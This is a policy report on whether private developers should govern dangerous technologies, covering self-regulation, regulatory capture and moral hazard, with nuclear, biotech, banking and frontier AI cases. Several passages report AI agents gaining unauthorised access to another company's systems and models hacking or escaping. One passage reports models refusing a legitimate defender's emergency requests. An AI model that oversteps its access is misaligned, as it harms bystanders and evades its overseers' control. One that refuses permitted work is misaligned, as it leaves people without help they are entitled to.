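# Governance of Dangerous Technologies by Private Developers: Self-Regulation, Regulatory Capture and Moral Hazard

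## What does it mean for private developers to govern a dangerous technology?

Under private governance of a dangerous technology, the companies that build and sell it also decide, alone or with others, how to contain its dangers. Banks, chemical makers, nuclear operators and aircraft manufacturers have all worked under some version of this arrangement. Since about 2023, much of the debate has centred on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they wrote most of the early safety rules for their own products.

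In this report, a technology is "dangerous" or "hazardous" if it can do large harm to people who neither built nor bought it, if few people understand it well enough to judge its safety, and if private companies own it. Kitchen knives fail the first two conditions because the harm they do is small and everybody understands them. Nuclear weapons meet both, but governments own them, so the profit motive matters much less. A commercial nuclear reactor meets all three. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a fairly minor cooling malfunction led to a partial meltdown. *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article in Live Science, recounts that investigators later traced the accident to badly designed instruments and alarms and to poor emergency training. People living near the plant had no way to inspect the equipment or the training.

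Frontier AI meets the same conditions. The law firm Baker Botts reports in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that in July 2026 a large number of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents belonged to OpenAI, and Hugging Face was a bystander.

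Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people who are not party to the activity that causes it. A household that heats with a wood stove gets all the warmth, but some of the smoke reaches its neighbours. Even without malice, the household burns more wood, or dirtier wood, than it would if it bore all the harm itself. A developer deciding how long to test a model before release faces the same calculation on a larger scale, because delay reduces its sales while part of the damage from a bad release falls on strangers.

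The problem is harder to correct because of information asymmetry, which means that the regulated firm knows more about its risks than the regulator or the public does. In the textbook case, the seller of a used car knows how often it has broken down and the buyer does not. The buyer can bring a mechanic to inspect the car, but most of the people qualified to inspect frontier AI work for the companies that develop it. In *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, written before the European Union passed its AI Act, Alyssa Wong of the University of Toronto warned that lawmakers who lack technical skill come to depend on the industry and feel pressure to leave the decisions to it.

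Developers' own knowledge is also limited, so a regulator who obtained all of it would still lack a good deal of information about the technology. Nat Purser, US policy director at an institute that campaigns for compulsory AI audits, told the Associated Press that stronger models are harder to oversee and that it is harder to tell why they act as they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

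### From a company's own policy to a public inspectorate

Self-regulation means that an industry, or a single firm in it, writes and enforces the rules for its own conduct. The term covers everything from a page of principles on a company's website to an organisation that can bar a stockbroker from the trade. An opinion article in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market American think tank, describes a continuum from professional ethics through technical standards to private bodies with enforcement powers from Congress. The table extends this continuum to the public inspectorate, in rough order of outside control.

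| Arrangement | Example | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can punish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's own policy | A developer's safety policy | The firm | The firm, or reviewers it picks | The firm's managers and board | The firm |
| Voluntary pledge | The Paris call on AI safety | Companies, often together with governments | Usually each signatory | Nobody formally; critics can shame a defaulter | Each signatory |
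| Industry code | The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme | A trade association | Members, or auditors they hire | The association, at most by expulsion | Members |
| Self-regulatory organisation (SRO) without a supervisor | The US nuclear industry's safety institute | The organisation | Its own reviewers | The organisation, through ratings and pressure from peers | Members |
| SRO under a supervisor | The US brokers' regulator, FINRA | The organisation, subject to a public agency's review | Its examiners, whom the agency oversees | The organisation, by fine, suspension or ban; the agency can also act | Members |
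| State-licensed private verifiers | California's scheme for AI auditors | The state sets the verifiers' criteria | A licensed private auditor | The state can end a verifier's status; action against the developer needs another law | Usually the audited company |
| Public agency with inspectors | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Legislature and agency | Public inspectors | The agency and the courts | Taxpayers, or firms through compulsory fees |

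A firm can write and withdraw its own policy faster than any other kind of rule. Wong cites Google's seven AI principles, which came with a promise to keep AI out of four areas of use. Google removed that promise in February 2025 without needing anyone's consent. A company can limit its own discretion somewhat by setting up an outside body to judge its decisions. Meta did this with its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what stays up on Facebook and Instagram. The board is legally separate from Meta and can rule quickly across borders, but Meta funds it, and Wong reports doubts about its independence and long-term survival.

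Public pledges let others see what developers have promised. Six governments, including those of Canada and France, and ten AI companies have backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies pledge to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was not yet clear how these commitments would be enforced. The governments of the United States and China had not signed, and neither had Google or Meta.

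Sometimes a government does the checking, but developers choose whether to take part. Under an executive order that President Trump issued in 2026, developers may give federal evaluators limited access to a model for a short period before release. In *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), BBB National Programs argues that such access is not accountability, which it says requires standards, independent evaluation and a way to compare a company's conduct with its promises. The organisation runs self-regulation programmes for American industries, so it has an interest in recommending more of them. Its distinction is still sound, because an evaluator who finds a fault but cannot order a repair can only give advice.

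A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members. It differs from a trade association with a code mainly because it employs people to inspect members' businesses, and members risk sanctions over what those people find. The American nuclear industry founded such a body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979. According to Live Science, public support for nuclear energy had dropped from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, so one company's failure was hurting utilities with clean records. No public agency supervises the institute the way one supervises the brokers' regulator. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects the same reactors, so the institute's history cannot show how an industry behaves without a public regulator.

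In American finance, a public agency directly supervises the private regulator. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, reviews those rules, inspects FINRA and hears appeals against its penalties. The City Journal article favours this model and proposes that the technology industry design a similar body, which Congress would then give powers of oversight and enforcement. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts only a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations and argues that they cannot replace public oversight.

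California took another route in September 2026 with two laws on AI auditors. One requires auditors to register with a state agency and to stay free of financial ties that would impair their judgement. The other creates a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to certify whether developers meet set safety outcomes. The agency decides what an IVO must demonstrate and can suspend or end its status. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the registration law, said the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so the state so far has more control over auditors than over the companies they would audit. Developers do have a legal incentive to hire one.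 If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, in the wording that Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* quotes.

At the far end of the range, a public agency writes detailed rules, sends its own inspectors and can stop the activity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors stationed at power plants and can order a reactor to shut down, but its money comes mostly from fees on the companies it regulates. Industry pays for nearly every arrangement in the table, so the source of the funds alone is a poor measure of independence. Whether the payer can stop paying matters more. A company that commissions a voluntary audit can hire a different auditor the next year if it dislikes the findings, while a reactor operator has no such power to cut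 off the commission.

The way an industry is governed can also change over time. Voluntary standards tend to gain legal force as courts and regulators begin to treat them as the measure of reasonable conduct and legislators copy them into statute. This has advantages, because an industry can draft and revise a standard faster than a parliament can pass a law. But Wong worries that the statute then keeps whatever commercial priorities shaped the original standard. The largest companies usually have the most say in drafting, since they can spare the people and the money.

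### Moral hazard and regulatory capture

Moral hazard is taking more risk, or less care, because someone else bears part of the loss. A cyclist whose insurer replaces any stolen bicycle in full has little reason to carry a heavy lock. The usual example in finance is a bank that lends more recklessly because its owners and creditors expect the state to rescue it.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Suppose a town's taxi owners come to dominate the board that issues taxi licences, and the board stops issuing new ones. Passengers then pay higher fares. Capture in this example produces a strict rule, though people often picture it only as the loosening of rules.

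Moral hazard concerns who bears the losses and regulatory capture concerns who controls the rules, so either can occur without the other. An unregulated developer has no regulator to capture, but it may still take risks with other people's safety. An industry that pays in full for every accident may still shape its regulator's rules to keep out competitors.

Moral hazard and regulatory capture also need different remedies. Compulsory insurance can make a company bear the losses it causes, but it doesn't stop a regulator from siding with the industry. Limits on officials moving into industry jobs protect the regulator's judgement but don't change who bears the losses. The two problems are also in tension. Outside control makes the public less dependent on a developer's own care, but it creates an office with power over the industry, which gives the industry a reason to try to influence that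 office.

### AI at the end of 2026

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the leading American models. Each has written and published a safety framework, a policy that sets out the safeguards it promises to apply if its models have certain dangerous capabilities. These frameworks began as self-regulation, but since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish one and to report critical safety incidents. Developers still choose most of what their frameworks contain.

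Other states are following with their own laws. According to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, New York's act takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, and Connecticut's law covers only internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. In the European Union, the AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents, and it allows the European Commission to fine them.

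The United States had no binding federal statute on the safety of frontier models in early December 2026. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that bills and discussion drafts were circulating in Congress without agreement on which ideas would survive. Two days earlier, Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were legislating without a comprehensive federal law. The year-end defence bill looked likely to include new restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*, but these would govern who may buy the hardware rather than the safety of models. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary, and the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would start without government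 oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Federal officials have used older powers in the meantime. The government took export-control action in June 2026 over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Neither power requires developers to meet a safety standard before they train or release a model.

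The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would come closer. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, but Trump is still in office and hostile to most restraints on the industry. Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was already rewriting the bill so that it would not override stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that she might go ahead without him.

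## Should the people who profit from a hazardous technology also contain it?

A company has a dual role when it both profits from a hazardous technology and decides how to contain it. A public agency has one too if it must both promote the technology and police it. Frontier AI developers have had a dual role since they began writing safety rules for their own models, and some of their leaders say they would rather not have it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". Fortune reported that when the interviewer asked who had elected him, he replied that no one had. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned governments not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

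Most defenders of the dual role therefore argue only that the developers are the best guardians available for now, whether or not they are good ones.

### The argument for letting the builders decide

The argument has four premises:

1. Only the people who build the technology understand its hazards well enough to contain them.
2. Rules that outsiders write arrive too late.
3. If careful builders abstain, less careful ones will lead.
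4. Builders lose reputation and customers when things go wrong, so they have reason to take care.

The conclusion is that the builders should decide how to contain the technology.

The premise about expertise has considerable support. Fortune (2026) largely concedes it for the present, while arguing for building up safety expertise outside the companies. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) says the nuclear industry policed itself successfully because it supplied the best experts, and warns that inspectors without such knowledge can do more harm than good. The article's author sits on the advisory board of the industry institute that does the reviewing.

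But developers are not the only ones with the relevant skill. OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, and the victim raised the alarm. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then produced a 91-page report on the incident. One panellist in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* said that they worked unpaid, without all the relevant files, and on $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's own models. If he is right, the outsiders had the skill but lacked money and some of the files, both of which a law could give them. Developers do know the most, and any scheme that leaves them out will be badly informed. They should therefore be included, but their knowledge does not justify letting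 them decide.

History mostly supports the argument that government regulation comes late. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* lists cases in which American rules followed the damage by years or decades. A court in effect outlawed hydraulic gold mining in 1884, after it had wrecked much of the Sacramento Valley. Doctors identified black lung in the mid-19th century, but the federal government did not oversee coal dust until 1969. Tom Wheeler (2025), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, names nuclear power as the one modern case in which government policy came before the business.

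These cases also count against the builders. For about a century, no federal rule stopped mine owners from controlling the dust themselves, and they knew their mines better than any official did. When public rules come late, somebody has to act in the meantime, but industries have a poor record of doing so. The delay is not permanent either. A writer in The Atlantic, thinking of the railroads, complained in 1881 that capital and industry had "outgrown the forces of our government", as quoted in City Journal. Congress set up a commission to regulate the railroads six years later.

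The premise about abstention explains why people who fear a technology would build it. Anthropic's version was a "race to the top", in which a safety-minded company at the frontier would make its rivals compete on safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, describes a less hopeful race, in which even worried developers are afraid to slow down because a rival company or country could get ahead. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports both views and adds that Amodei, in his essay on pacing AI development, now thinks competition on safety is not enough. Steven Koonin, a physicist who writes on technology policy, argues that even a government can't keep a capability from existing by acting alone, since the knowledge is public and the computing power is for sale. If he is right, a single company that abstained would achieve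 even less.

A developer may justify joining the race by saying that it is more careful than its rivals, but every developer can say this, and they can't all be right. Each new entrant also adds competition, so a careful company may speed up the race it hoped to make safer. More importantly, being careful justifies only taking part in the race, not avoiding public oversight. A careful developer could hold the lead just as well under public inspection, provided that its rivals were inspected too.

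The last premise is that accidents cost the builders dearly. Live Science describes AI companies as hostages of one another, because one company's failure could tarnish them all. This gives the industry a reason to take care, but it gives each company a smaller one. Suppose an industry has five equal companies, and an accident at one of them costs the industry $100 million in lost sales, spread evenly. The company at fault loses $20 million and its rivals lose the other $80 million. Customers who know which company was at fault will punish it more heavily, but whether they find out often depends on what the company discloses. The people injured are often not customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

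Investors have been forgiving so far. Anthropic was among the companies that reported hacking incidents by their own models in 2026. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites press reports that the company was still preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows what the valuation would have been without the incidents, but it gives little reason to rely on reputation alone.

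### The case against

The oldest objection is that no one should be a judge in their own case. In 1852 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor in favour of a canal company because he owned shares in it. The judges did not believe that the shares had influenced him, but losing parties can't know what influenced a judge and still need to be able to trust the court.

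Gabriela Ramos likewise argues in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones assessing its risks and deciding how much risk society accepts. Her position leaves room for companies to take part in those decisions. People often judge their own case when little is at stake or when others can easily check. A baker, for example, decides whether yesterday's cream is still good, and a customer can smell it. The objection to companies judging their own risks is stronger for frontier AI because the potential harm is large and outsiders have difficulty checking those judgments.

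Another objection applies even if the builders have all the expertise they claim. An engineer can estimate the chance that a cheap bridge will collapse, but how much danger commuters should accept in exchange for lower tolls depends on what people value and who bears the danger. The engineer has no more standing to decide that than anyone else who crosses the bridge. Altman told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times column. He may be right, and his knowledge of OpenAI's models helps him judge how likely the bad things are, but it gives him no special authority to accept them on behalf of the people they would happen to.

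Everybody imposes risks on strangers without asking, and a defender of private developers can cite drivers as an example. But legislatures require drivers to obey speed limits, carry insurance and hold a licence they can lose, so the example is a better argument for public rules than against them.

The third objection is that a stake in the outcome can bias even honest people. In a 1995 experiment, the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues gave students the same file on a real lawsuit over a road accident, assigned them to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side, and asked them to guess what a judge had awarded. An accurate guess earned a cash bonus, so nobody gained by exaggerating. Among students who knew their side before reading the file, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. The gap was only about $6,900 among those who learned their side afterwards,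 which suggests that having a side biased how students read the file. Students with a few dollars at stake differ greatly from executives with billions, but it is hard to see why larger stakes would make people more neutral.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley came to a similar view from experience. Both sat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, which could in principle overrule commercial interests. The board's most important decision, dismissing Altman as chief executive in November 2023, was reversed within days. In *Two former OpenAI board members say AI firms can’t be left to govern themselves* (2024), Toner and McCauley wrote that they had joined the board cautiously optimistic that the company's structure could serve as a model for others, but concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the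 board after the dispute, rejected their account. This is a single case, and Toner and McCauley were on the losing side of it. Still, few companies had done as much on paper to protect their directors from commercial pressure.

Commercial pressure on AI developers has grown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes this harder (Fortune, 2025). According to the Common Dreams article on public offerings, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of that. A manager who would have to pay for idle computers during a pause has a strong reason to find the evidence for one unconvincing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points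 out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Karpf's objection doesn't depend on bad faith, and he is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, makes the most political case against self-regulation in a 2026 essay. She thinks self-regulation rests on an unspoken belief that American democracy can't manage the risk, and she cites railroads, banks, drugs and nuclear energy as evidence that it can. She uses Meta as a warning. From about 2018 the company set up bodies to oversee its own conduct, but she believes they were meant more to hold off government scrutiny than to provide oversight. Jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

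### Asilomar, where scientists set their own limits

The best precedent for the dual role comes from biology. In the early 1970s researchers learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms, and some of them worried that a bacterium carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues did so. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume.

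They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each kind of experiment. Low-risk work needed ordinary good practice, while riskier work needed sealed cabinets and special laboratories. They also asked for weakened strains of bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. They put off a few kinds of experiment altogether. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety built up.

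The 1975 Asilomar conference supports the strongest arguments for letting a technology's developers also contain it. The scientists saw the hazard before anyone else and wrote workable rules before any known accident, faster than any legislature would have. But most of them worked for universities and public institutes. A delay meant losing time and perhaps credit for a discovery, and few fell behind a rival because the pause applied to everyone. Berg wrote in 2008 that the scientists of 1975 could speak freely because they worked in public institutions, and that this had become much less common.

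Commercial stakes were still small when the Asilomar conference produced a way to govern the field, just before the field became an industry. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before the meeting. One of the two inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, shortly before the guidelines came out. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers, so private companies could choose whether to follow them.

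A few lawyers and a number of journalists attended the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, but hardly anyone spoke for the technicians who would handle the organisms or for people who lived near the laboratories. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private.

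The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up that complaint in 1976, when Harvard University planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments. The city council asked for a halt to such work and appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides, and in early 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council made these recommendations law. The residents had largely accepted the experts' judgement, which suggests that the scientists' rules were good, but the vote also gave the rules the consent of people who would bear the risk.

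### The Atomic Energy Commission, a public body with a dual role

A government agency that both promotes and regulates a hazardous technology can have a conflict of interest even if it makes no profit. The Atomic Energy Commission held both roles for twenty years. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed American companies to own reactors and made the commission responsible for encouraging the new industry, licensing its reactors and keeping the public safe from them. The commission had no shareholders, but its officials measured success by the number of reactors built, and an alarming safety finding threatened the programme they had spent their careers on.

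In 1964 and 1965 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory updated an older estimate of the worst accident a reactor could have. Reactors had grown, and the new figures were much worse. The Atomic Energy Commission did not publish them until 1973, after an outsider requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts questioned the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor after a pipe break, and critics accused the commission of playing down their doubts.

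In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving licensing and inspection to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Khan counts nuclear energy among the technologies that America regulated successfully, and Wheeler is right that public policy came first there. But that policy had this conflict built into it, which Congress took two decades to remove.

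Even then the separation was incomplete. The statute changed legal duties at once, but the new regulator inherited the old agency's staff and habits, which were slower to change. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced regulatory practice.

Congress might put authority over AI in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend dangerous work, and OpenAI has proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the department, become the main federal overseer. An agency there would need considerable protection from the rest of the department to avoid the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it.

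### Who may use the most dangerous models?

Developers now make decisions of this kind about individual customers. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. At that level a model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found such flaws in a hardened web browser and an operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

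OpenAI set the threshold, tested the model against it, judged that the model had crossed it, designed extra safeguards and judged these sufficient for release. During this process, it delayed parts of the work for some weeks. It then limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company said it was also working with governments and safety organisations to test the model, ITPro reported, but it made the release decision itself.

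Anthropic offers one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as "the same underlying model" with safeguards lifted in some areas, goes to selected defenders of computer networks and infrastructure in collaboration with the US government. The programme, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and in June the company said it was adding about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

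The companies have a serious reason for selective access, because a model that can find a flaw for its owner to repair can also find it for a thief. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in one test a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. General release would arm attackers, while withholding the model from everyone would leave defenders unprepared when attackers get something similar. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, says it wants to reach "trusted defenders everywhere before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale". Somebody has to decide who gets access, and the developer can monitor how customers use the model and cut them off within minutes.

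The company that chooses who is on the list also sells to them, which creates a conflict of interest. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and declined to name the organisations among its testers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it chose the defenders who protect the most people or those likely to become the best customers. Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5 as for the restricted version, which is slight evidence against a commercial motive. Even so, the list of partners has commercial value, because large companies that learn to depend on a model early may stay with it.

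A developer can also harm others by being too cautious. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company asked Anthropic's models for help with its defence, but they refused because the requests resembled hacking. Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model instead. Anthropic's safeguard was sensible enough for ordinary users, but it shut out a legitimate defender in an emergency. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to obstruct some legitimate work at first, too. No federal statute sets out who should qualify for access or gives rejected applicants a right of appeal.

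Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, call this dependence "innovation by permission". In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), they argue that the most immediate risk in AI is that decisions are concentrated in a few people who answer mainly to themselves and their shareholders. Tech Policy Press says Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold Mythos may have been responsible, but that safety shouldn't depend on which chief executive is in charge. The same article questions whether a federal review run by intelligence officials and influenced by the industry would be any better. That doubt is reasonable, because the US government is among Astra's testers, and an agency that wants the strongest version of a model for its own use is a poor judge of who else should have it.

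Medicine divides this work between drug makers and the government. A company that makes morphine does not choose which doctors may prescribe it. States license the doctors, a federal agency registers those who handle controlled drugs, and manufacturers must report suspicious orders. The opioid epidemic showed how badly this can fail when companies don't report and officials don't act. But the criteria are public, a doctor who loses a registration can contest it, and the maker still contributes what it knows about its own sales. A similar rule for AI would leave monitoring to the developer and let a public body decide who qualifies for access.

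### Can experts advise while others decide?

The nuclear article in the Los Angeles Times separates two jobs of regulation that people often treat as one. The first is to learn about new risks and spread the lessons, and the second is to impose binding rules and penalties. The builders' expertise qualifies them well for the first job but poorly for the second. Drug approval already divides the work this way. The manufacturer knows its drug best and runs most of the trials, but it has to give the data to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether to approve the drug.

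However, advice can turn into control when the people receiving it can't check it. An official who sees only a company's own options and estimates will usually approve what the company proposes. Separation therefore requires the officials who decide to have their own expertise. Wheeler and Baer want an expert federal agency. OODA Loop reported that Toner called in 2024 for outside auditors and mandatory disclosure of what AI systems can do and how companies manage the risks. The two proposals fit together, since an agency would need the disclosed information to check companies' claims.

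Speed is a more awkward problem, because a developer whose agents have escaped should not have to wait for a hearing before stopping them. Releasing a model is much less urgent. A law could therefore let developers halt or restrict a model whenever they like, and require outside consent only to release one above a set level of danger. This would use developers' knowledge where it is most valuable and keep their commercial interest out of release decisions, which it distorts most. Rivals abroad would still gain some time, so how strict the rule could be would depend on how far other countries cooperated.

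The hardest question is whether any public body is fit to make the decision. Khan wants prosecutors to apply existing liability and consumer protection law now, and Congress to add compulsory testing, independent supervision and the break-up of the largest AI companies. But she also describes a Congress distorted by money, courts that are lenient on corporate lawbreaking, and an executive branch marked by "naked corruption". A defender of self-regulation could cite those criticisms in support. Khan answers that these faults should be repaired, and that companies with a financial interest are no substitute for a government that works badly. She is right about the principle, but the repairs will take years, while developers release models every few months.

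For now, the developers both profit from the technology and are responsible for containing it. Under the White House accord of September 2026, they promised internal controls and outside auditors. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

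## How does protection from losses lead banks to take more risk?

Developers who contain their own technology are likely to take less care if other people bear part of the losses. This problem is called moral hazard, and economists have studied it most closely in banking, where governments have protected depositors for decades and researchers can measure the losses in money. The United States set up the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed. When an insured bank fails, the FDIC repays its depositors up to a limit, now generally $250,000 per depositor at each bank.

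This protection is meant to prevent bank runs. A bank takes deposits that customers may withdraw at any time and lends the money for years, so even a sound bank can't repay everyone at once. If enough customers believe a rumour that it is failing, their withdrawals will make it fail. Insurance removes customers' reason to rush to withdraw their money, but also their reason to ask what the bank does with it.

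### A bank with two projects

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, of which insured depositors supplied 90 and the owners supplied 10. The owners' share is called equity or capital. Assume for simplicity that the deposits earn no interest and the owners care only about their average return. The bank can invest its assets in a safe project that returns 105 for certain, or in a risky one that returns either 130 or 60 with equal chance. The risky project returns 95 on average, which is less than the bank invested.

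If the risky project returns 130, the owners repay the depositors and keep 40. If it returns 60, the bank is 30 short. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so the owners get nothing but don't have to cover the shortfall. The insurer pays the missing 30.

| | Safe project | Risky project, if it succeeds | Risky project, if it fails | Risky project, on average |
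|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 105 | 130 | 60 | 95 |
| Depositors receive | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Owners receive | 15 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Insurer pays | 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 |

The owners prefer the risky project because it earns them 20 on average, compared with 15 from the safe one, even though its total return is 10 lower. The insurer's average loss of 15 equals the owners' gain of 5 plus the 10 reduction in total return.

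Without insurance, depositors who could see the bank's choice would make the risky project unattractive to its owners. Depositors would get back only 60 if the project failed, so they would demand 120 if it succeeded to break even. The owners would then keep 10 half the time, or 5 on average, and would choose the safe project. Economists call this pressure from creditors market discipline. Most small savers could not judge a bank's loans anyway, so insuring them weakens market discipline less than protecting large, well-informed creditors does.

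The owners' choice also depends on how much of their own money is at stake. Suppose the same bank has deposits of 60 and equity of 40. The safe project leaves the owners with 45. The risky one leaves them with 70 or nothing, which is 35 on average, so they prefer the safe project. The insurer pays nothing in either case, because the bad outcome still covers the deposits. With these two projects, the owners prefer the risky one only if equity is below 20.

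This is the basic argument for capital requirements, which make owners fund a minimum share of a bank's assets themselves. The required amount depends on how risky the assets are, and large banks have helped measure that risk with their own models.

An insurer could also charge for risk. A premium of 15 on the risky project would reduce the owners' average gain from 20 to 5, so they would choose the safe one. But the insurer would have to know which project the bank had chosen, and the bank has little reason to admit that it chose the risky one.

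### Deposit insurance as a put option

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price. A farmer with the right to sell wheat at 90 a tonne gains 30 a tonne if the market price falls to 60, and ignores the option if the price rises to 130. *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (Merton, 1977) treats deposit insurance as a put option. When a bank's assets are worth less than its deposits, the owners in effect sell the assets to the insurer for the full amount of the deposits. The insurer loses the difference.

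The option becomes more valuable as the bank takes more risk, even if the average value of its assets stays the same. Suppose a bank owes 90 to depositors and its assets are equally likely to be worth 110 or 90. The insurer never pays, because the assets always cover the deposits. If the assets will be worth 130 or 70 instead, the insurer pays 20 half the time, or 10 on average. If they will be worth 150 or 50, it pays 40 half the time, or 20 on average. The assets are worth 100 on average in all three cases, but the owners collect all the extra gains while the insurer covers the extra losses.

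Merton calculated a fair premium with the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published for share options in 1973. In its simplest form, the premium per dollar of deposits is

g = Φ(h₂) − Φ(h₁)/d, with h₁ = (ln d − s²/2)/s and h₂ = h₁ + s.

Here d is deposits divided by assets, s is the volatility of the assets over the period of the insurance, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a bank with deposits equal to 90% of its assets, doubling volatility from 10% to 20% raises the fair premium about fivefold, from about 0.8% of deposits to about 4%.

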